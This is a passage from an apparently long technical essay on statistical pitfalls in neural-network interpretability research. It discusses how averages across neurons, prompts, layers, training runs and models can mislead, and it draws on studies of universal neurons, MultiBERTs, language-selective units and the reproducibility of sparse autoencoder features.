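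Smith and Ell reveal sudden learning by aligning each person's curve at the block where that person first reached a lasting accuracy of 83%, and then averaging the curves. If a researcher aligned neurons in a similar way, each at its largest upward jump between successive pairs, noise alone would create a jump of more than 0.5 in the average, because the similarities within a neuron have a standard deviation of 0.16. The researcher would therefore have to repeat the alignment with shuffled activations and check whether the real jump was larger.

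A single neuron's 99 pairs provide little evidence. If similarity were 0.12 higher in the top ten pairs than in the other 89, the difference would be just over two standard errors, even if we ignore the dependence between pairs that share a token. More text would make the ranking more accurate but would not add any pairs. Using every pair among tokens of similar rank would add some, since ten tokens form 45 pairs, only nine of which are successive.

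### Average and per-prompt causal effects

Averages can mislead in the same way when researchers intervene on a model. In a typical experiment, they switch off one component, such as a neuron, measure how much this changes the model's answer to each prompt, and average the changes. Here the prompts are the members, and the average is the group result.

Suppose that switching off a neuron raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.3 on prompts of type P and lowers it by 0.2 on prompts of type Q:

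| Prompts of type P | Prompts of type Q | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 70 | 30 | +0.15 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 |

With 70 prompts of type P and 30 of type Q, the average effect is 0.15, more than six standard errors above zero. But no single prompt has an effect of 0.15, and on 30 of them the effect is negative. With 40 prompts of type P and 60 of type Q, the researcher would conclude that the neuron has no effect, although it has one on every prompt. The neuron is the same in both cases, so the average depends partly on which prompts the researcher chose.

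*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note from 2024, describes two real cases. In one, the model completes sentences such as "When Ann and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a book to". A sparse autoencoder feature was active only when the sentence mentioned the repeated name first, as in "When Ben and Ann went to the shop", but it seemed important on average over the whole dataset.

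The other case concerns steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in some direction. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect grew smoothly as steering became stronger, but steering pushed the answer the wrong way for a significant fraction of the questions.

In the discussion below the note, its author recommends reporting the variance along with the average. If researchers already suspect a particular cause, such as the order of the names, they can also calculate how much of the variance it explains. The author warns that testing many causes would look like p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

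In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much causal effects in GPT-2 small vary from input to input. They scored the connections between the model's parts, such as attention heads and whole MLP layers, rather than individual neurons. For each connection and each input, they ran the model normally, then again with that one connection carrying the value it would have had on an altered input. The score is the resulting change in the model's output. Because these exact scores take a lot of computation, they calculated them only for the two-name task and for one in which the model must complete a year so that it comes after a year already given.

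The standard deviation of a connection's exact score across inputs was often about half its average, a coefficient of variation of 0.5. The coefficient was often above 1 with edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the scores from gradients. Much of the variation in the estimated scores therefore comes from the approximation, not the model.

If the scores are roughly normal, a coefficient of 0.5 means that the effect varies a lot in size but has the opposite sign on only about 2% of inputs. With a coefficient of 1, it has the opposite sign on about 16%. The exact scores therefore don't suggest that reversals like those in the steering example are common for a typical connection. Reversals could be much more common if the scores fall into two groups, as with the prompts of types P and Q.

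An average can be reliable even when the inputs vary widely, if there are enough of them. When the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) is 0.5, 25 independent inputs reduce the standard error to 10% of the average. When it is 1, that takes 100 inputs. Errors matter more when researchers use the averages to select a circuit, because even small ones can move many connections across the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets 100 times and selected a new circuit each time, using a refined version of the gradient method. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two of these circuits was 0.561, measured as the number of connections they shared divided by the number in at least one of them. At that overlap, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

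### When a result carries over

A finding at one level can also hold at the other if researchers measure the same quantity at both, the effect is similar across neurons, and the measured neurons are representative of those the conclusion covers.

A researcher can check whether the quantity is the same at both levels by writing out both formulas. The average slope of 0.06 in layer 0 passes this check because it is the mean of slopes calculated within individual neurons. A pooled slope fails unless the slopes within and between neurons agree. Units of measurement can also differ unnoticed. The average slope is smaller in layer 1 than in layer 0 (0.04 against 0.06), but the average rho is larger (0.13 against 0.10). Both can be true if core-token activations are spread about twice as widely in layer 1, since scale affects the slope but not rho. A claim that convergence is "stronger" in one layer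 therefore has to specify the measure.

How similar the effects are depends on the spread of the true values, not on the precision of their average. If the true rhos in layer 0 follow the normal model that fits the published shares, 95% of them lie between about −0.12 and 0.32. The average of 0.10 is a sensible first guess for an untested neuron, but even the sign could be wrong. Alongside the average, researchers can report this kind of range or the share of neurons with the opposite sign after allowing for noise. For causal effects, they can likewise report the share of prompts on which the effect reverses, with separate averages for each known type of prompt.

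The easiest way to get a representative sample of neurons is to draw it at random before looking at their results. When a method can use only some neurons, researchers can compare them with the rest on a measure available for all neurons. The 2025 study of clusters kept only the 2,194 neurons in layer 0 whose clusters were large enough. The same group had already calculated a convergence slope for every neuron in the layer, so it could compare the average slope of those 2,194 with that of the 4,206 it left out. A clear difference would show that the selected neurons are unusual in a way that matters for the conclusion. If there were no difference, they could still be unusual in how their tokens cluster, because the study selected them by cluster size.

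## Does a finding about one layer hold for other layers, training runs and models?

Pichat and colleagues tested 12,800 neurons, all from layers 0 and 1 of a single trained network with 48 layers. They therefore sampled two layers, one training run and one model, and testing more neurons from those two layers would not increase any of these counts.

### Two layers out of 48

Most measures of convergence were higher in layer 1 than in layer 0. The average rho was 0.13 in layer 1 and 0.10 in layer 0, and 85.23% of slopes were positive in layer 1, compared with 79.59% in layer 0. These differences suggest that convergence strengthens with depth, but they are not separate pieces of evidence for a trend, because all the measures compare the same two layers. If depth made no difference, layer 1 would still show more convergence than layer 0 about half the time.

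Adding layers would help, but less than one might expect, because neighbouring layers are likely to resemble each other. Each layer adds its output to a running sum that is passed to the next, so layer 1 receives the token embeddings plus whatever layer 0 added. If each layer's average rho equals the previous layer's plus an independent random step, equally likely to be up or down, four layers have a 1 in 8 chance of rising in perfect order. If every ordering of the layers were equally likely, the chance would be 1 in 24.

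A trend in the early layers may also reverse later. Gurnee and colleagues examined how each neuron in GPT-2 medium affects the probability of each possible next token. Neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, became more and more common from about halfway through the network. Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set suddenly became much more common. Data from the first two layers would not have been enough to predict either change.

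Layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 XL may be unusual. The most common type of recurring neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found was the "unigram" neuron, which activates for a single word or part of a word, and most of these were in the first two layers. A unigram neuron for "on" would probably have variants such as "On" at the top of its list of core-tokens and less related tokens further down. Because variants of a word tend to have similar embeddings, this would look like categorical convergence. If many neurons in layers 0 and 1 are of this type, convergence could be weaker in later layers.

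OpenAI's data cover all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, so a researcher could calculate the complete profile without having to generalise to other layers. Another training run might have a different profile, though, so a test of the trend would need to use training runs as the statistical unit. If depth had no effect, the chance of five independent runs all showing a rising trend would be 1 in 32.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

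In the best-known comparison of individual neurons across training runs, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) took each neuron in one GPT-2 network and found the most closely correlated neuron in each of four others. All five networks had the same design and training data but different random initial weights.

The highest of 98,304 correlations will be fairly high even if no neuron truly matches, so the researchers needed a baseline. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which replaces the neurons with arbitrary mixtures of them, and searched again for the best match. The "excess correlation" of neuron i is the average difference over the other four networks, m:

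excess_i = ¼ Σ_m (best correlation with a neuron in m − best correlation with a mixture in m)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded its average baseline by more than 0.5. For example, a neuron with averages of 0.85 and 0.30 has an excess of 0.55 and qualifies. They acknowledged that there is no principled basis for this threshold. About 1.3% of neurons passed in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia-160M, another small model, and 4.16% passed in GPT-2 small. The often-quoted range of 1% to 5% comes from these results.

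The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations, and their activations were mostly low with occasional very high values. Most other neurons had activations (before the function σ) that roughly followed a normal distribution. A study that examines only neurons with clear interpretations may therefore overestimate how many neurons would recur.

If GPT-2 XL is similar, a new training run would probably contain no close match for neuron 113 of layer 1, the one associated with "Denmark" and "vanilla". But the measure compares single neurons, so it could miss a function that one neuron performs in the first run and three neurons share in another. The low percentage of matches therefore does not mean that 95% to 99% of what a network learns is unique to one run.

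### Why a layer average can be stable when its neurons are not

A layer's average rho can be the same in every training run even if individual neurons' rhos differ, as long as the distribution of rhos is the same. Gurnee and colleagues also found this kind of stability. The rise in neurons that promote tokens and the late switch to neurons that suppress them followed nearly the same course through the layers in all five GPT-2 medium networks.

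Only more training runs can show whether convergence is equally stable. If five runs gave average rhos of 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13 in layer 0, their mean would be 0.11, and a t-test that treated each run as one case would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.13. Treating all 32,000 neurons as independent, with the standard deviation of 0.152 estimated earlier for layer 0, would give an interval of 0.108 to 0.112, less than a tenth as wide. Four of the five run averages would fall outside that interval, at least five half-widths from its centre.

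A function can also recur across training runs while the neuron that performs it changes. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) switched off units one at a time in an older kind of language model with 1,300 units and measured the damage to grammatical agreement. A few units mattered far more than the rest, so the researchers trained 19 more networks with the same settings. In all 20 networks, switching off at least one unit caused a drop more than 17 standard deviations from the average effect of switching off a unit. If fewer than 86% of training runs produced such a unit, the chance of finding one in all 20 networks would be below 5%.

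Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* treats trained networks as the cases from the start. It proposes deriving a prediction from a supposed mechanism, registering it, and testing it on networks that nobody has yet examined. In a demonstration on 300 new recurrent networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they identified 92% of the true cases. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. So many networks were available because networks this small take little compute to train.

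### Resampling training runs and test examples together

Results can vary between training runs and between test examples. To help researchers separate these two sources of variation, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues released 25 versions of BERT in *The MultiBERTs* (2021). The versions differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data.

They also described the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for estimating uncertainty from both sources. It works like resampling neurons and tokens separately within a layer, with training runs in place of neurons and test examples in place of tokens. Each time, the researcher evaluates all the resampled runs on the same resampled set of examples and averages the results over the runs.

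Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their measure was the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a system's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the actual share of men and women in it. Among the 25 original training runs, the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a study of one run could have reported a weak correlation or a strong one.

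The researchers then compared two remedies, both of which use training text with swapped gendered pronouns. One gives an existing model some extra training on this text, and the other trains a new model on it from the start. The average correlation was 0.256 with the first and 0.192 with the second. Whether this difference is significant depends on what the researcher resamples:

| Resampled | p-value for the difference |
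|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the runs treats the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest, and resampling only the occupations does the same for the 25 runs. Only the last row supports a conclusion about new runs and new occupations, and the difference in that row could easily be due to chance.

To apply the same method to the convergence tests, a researcher would resample training runs and token types. The neurons don't need to be resampled separately if they are nested in runs and the researcher averages over them. Sellam and colleagues handle repeated fine-tuning of the same BERT network this way, averaging over the repetitions within each resampled run.

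### Models as cases

Different models vary in size, vocabulary and training data as well as in their random starts, so a result that recurs across models is stronger evidence than one that recurs across runs of the same design. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain research to look for units that specialise in language. They compared each unit's activations on 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and selected the units with the largest difference. Their units are the entries of each layer's output vector, not MLP neurons.

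They located such units in 18 models and switched them off in 10. Switching off 0.125% of a model's units lowered its scores on language tests, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, while switching off randomly chosen units had little effect. The reported p-value is below 5⁻⁴³, or about 10⁻³⁰.

Ten models are too few to give a p-value of 10⁻³⁰. With an effect size of 0.8, a paired t-test on ten models gives t = 0.8 × √10 = 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.03. Reaching 10⁻³⁰ at that effect size would take at least 200 cases, so each case must have been something smaller than a model. The most likely candidates are the 105 subtasks of the three language tests, counted separately in each model, which would make 1,050 cases. Those cases are not independent, because one model's results on related grammar tasks will tend to rise and fall together.

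The conclusion about language probably holds even if each model counts as a single observation. AlKhamissi and colleagues report severe deficits in all ten models they tested. If language units mattered more than random ones in every model, the probability of that agreement by chance would be 1 in 1,024. The models are not fully independent, however, because they include two versions of GPT-2, three of LLaMA and two of Gemma. Counting the six model families instead gives a probability of 1 in 64.

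The evidence for other specialised units is weaker. By the same method, only three of the ten models had units specialised for reasoning, and four had units for social inference. If the ten models were a random sample of all models, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from 7% to 65%. The researchers also report a significant result for the three models as a group, but they chose those models because they showed the effect.

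Some studies calculate uncertainty across models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) switched off the 1% of units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, and calculated confidence intervals over the models. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, but the average drop for each model ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. With models as the cases, the 95% interval for the overall average runs from about 1 to 14 points. Gemma and Mistral together account for 63% of the sum of the seven models' average drops.

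The gap between individual and group results in the GPT-2 XL studies also appears when models are tested one at a time. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers switched off units selective for either Chinese or English in 17 models. Both halves of the expected pattern were significant in only five models, but the combined effect was significant in all 17. The lower count could mean that few models separate the languages cleanly, or that 44 sentences per language were too few to detect the separation in each model.

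Testing more models does not correct a flaw in the method that affects them all. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the search for language units may pick out units with unusually extreme activations, and that setting these to zero can do damage unrelated to language. If so, ten models would give the same result because of this flaw. Kryvosheieva and colleagues addressed a similar concern by splitting grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups and repeating the search. If the search favoured extreme units, it should have selected the same ones repeatedly, but the selected sets overlapped by only about 1%. The performance drops also remained when they set units to their average activation instead of zero.

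Findings from GPT-2 may also not hold for more capable models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. On average, tasks of the same kind, such as two tests of social reasoning, shared 12.9% of these neurons, and tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%. All six models showed this pattern. GPT-2 separated language from reasoning but did not separate formal, physical and social reasoning from each other, perhaps because it could not do the reasoning tasks.

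In the same study, switching off one task's neurons reduced accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5 points on tasks of different kinds. The error bars for these effects show variation over pairs of tasks, after averaging over models. The 2,070 pairs come from 46 tasks, so they overlap heavily, much as pairs of core-tokens do. All six models showed the pattern, which is better evidence than the error bars that a seventh would show it too.

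### Are neurons the right explanatory unit?

A more basic objection is that researchers should not expect neurons to recur, because neurons are not what the network's knowledge consists of. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, an idea called superposition. On this view, a layer's activations x are approximately a sum of features:

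x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active it is, and b is a constant vector. Using a sparse autoencoder, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, which they found easier to interpret than the neurons.

They also argue that neurons can have several meanings without superposition. Imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different token. If the neuron detects only the first kind, the network can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two kinds, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens. This lowers the loss to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two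 meanings.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons with learned features put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of the MLP, after W_out has mixed the neurons together. When they used the neurons' activations instead, they needed about a hundredth as many components to account for a model's choice of singular or plural verbs. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance then closed the remaining gap between neurons and learned features.

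In a test of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the activation of a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. Neurons also have a practical advantage over autoencoder features, because an autoencoder reproduces a model's activations only approximately.

These results show that a small set of neurons can control a behaviour, but each neuron in the set may have other meanings elsewhere. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For the question about Dallas, their method found 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These results do not show whether the same neurons or features would appear in another training run.

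### Do learned features recur?

Researchers who replace neurons with autoencoder features face the same statistical questions, and must also ask whether the features depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across random starts.

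*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement in GPT-2. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on layer 7, and counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average probability of reappearing was about 75%. Most features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few fell in between. The 75% and the 30% are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and numbers of features.

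Removing the features that reappeared damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features activated less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

Together, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every autoencoder, even though their individual directions changed, so they were not pure noise. Suppose that one autoencoder has three features at right angles, and another has a feature that combines them equally. That feature's cosine similarity with each of the three is 1/√3, or 0.58, so it counts as missing from the first autoencoder, even though the first can represent it perfectly as a combination of the three. The same reasoning could explain why few neurons recur across training runs even when much of the information in a layer does.

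A count of features can depend on which autoencoder the researcher trained. For example, the estimate that about 25% of a model's features relate to sentiment came from a single set of learned features. Training several autoencoders would show how much such a percentage varies. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that reconstructing activations well does not show that an autoencoder's features are the only possible ones.

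It would not show how much the percentage varies between language models. All 96 of the GPT-2 autoencoders describe one layer of one trained network, so they count as a single training run:

| What researchers repeat | Example | What the repeats have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the autoencoder | 96 autoencoders (Gerasimov and colleagues) | The trained language model and the layer |
| Training of the language model | 25 BERT networks (Sellam and colleagues) | The design and the training data |
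| Choice of language model | 10 models (AlKhamissi and colleagues) | The test materials and the method of selecting units |
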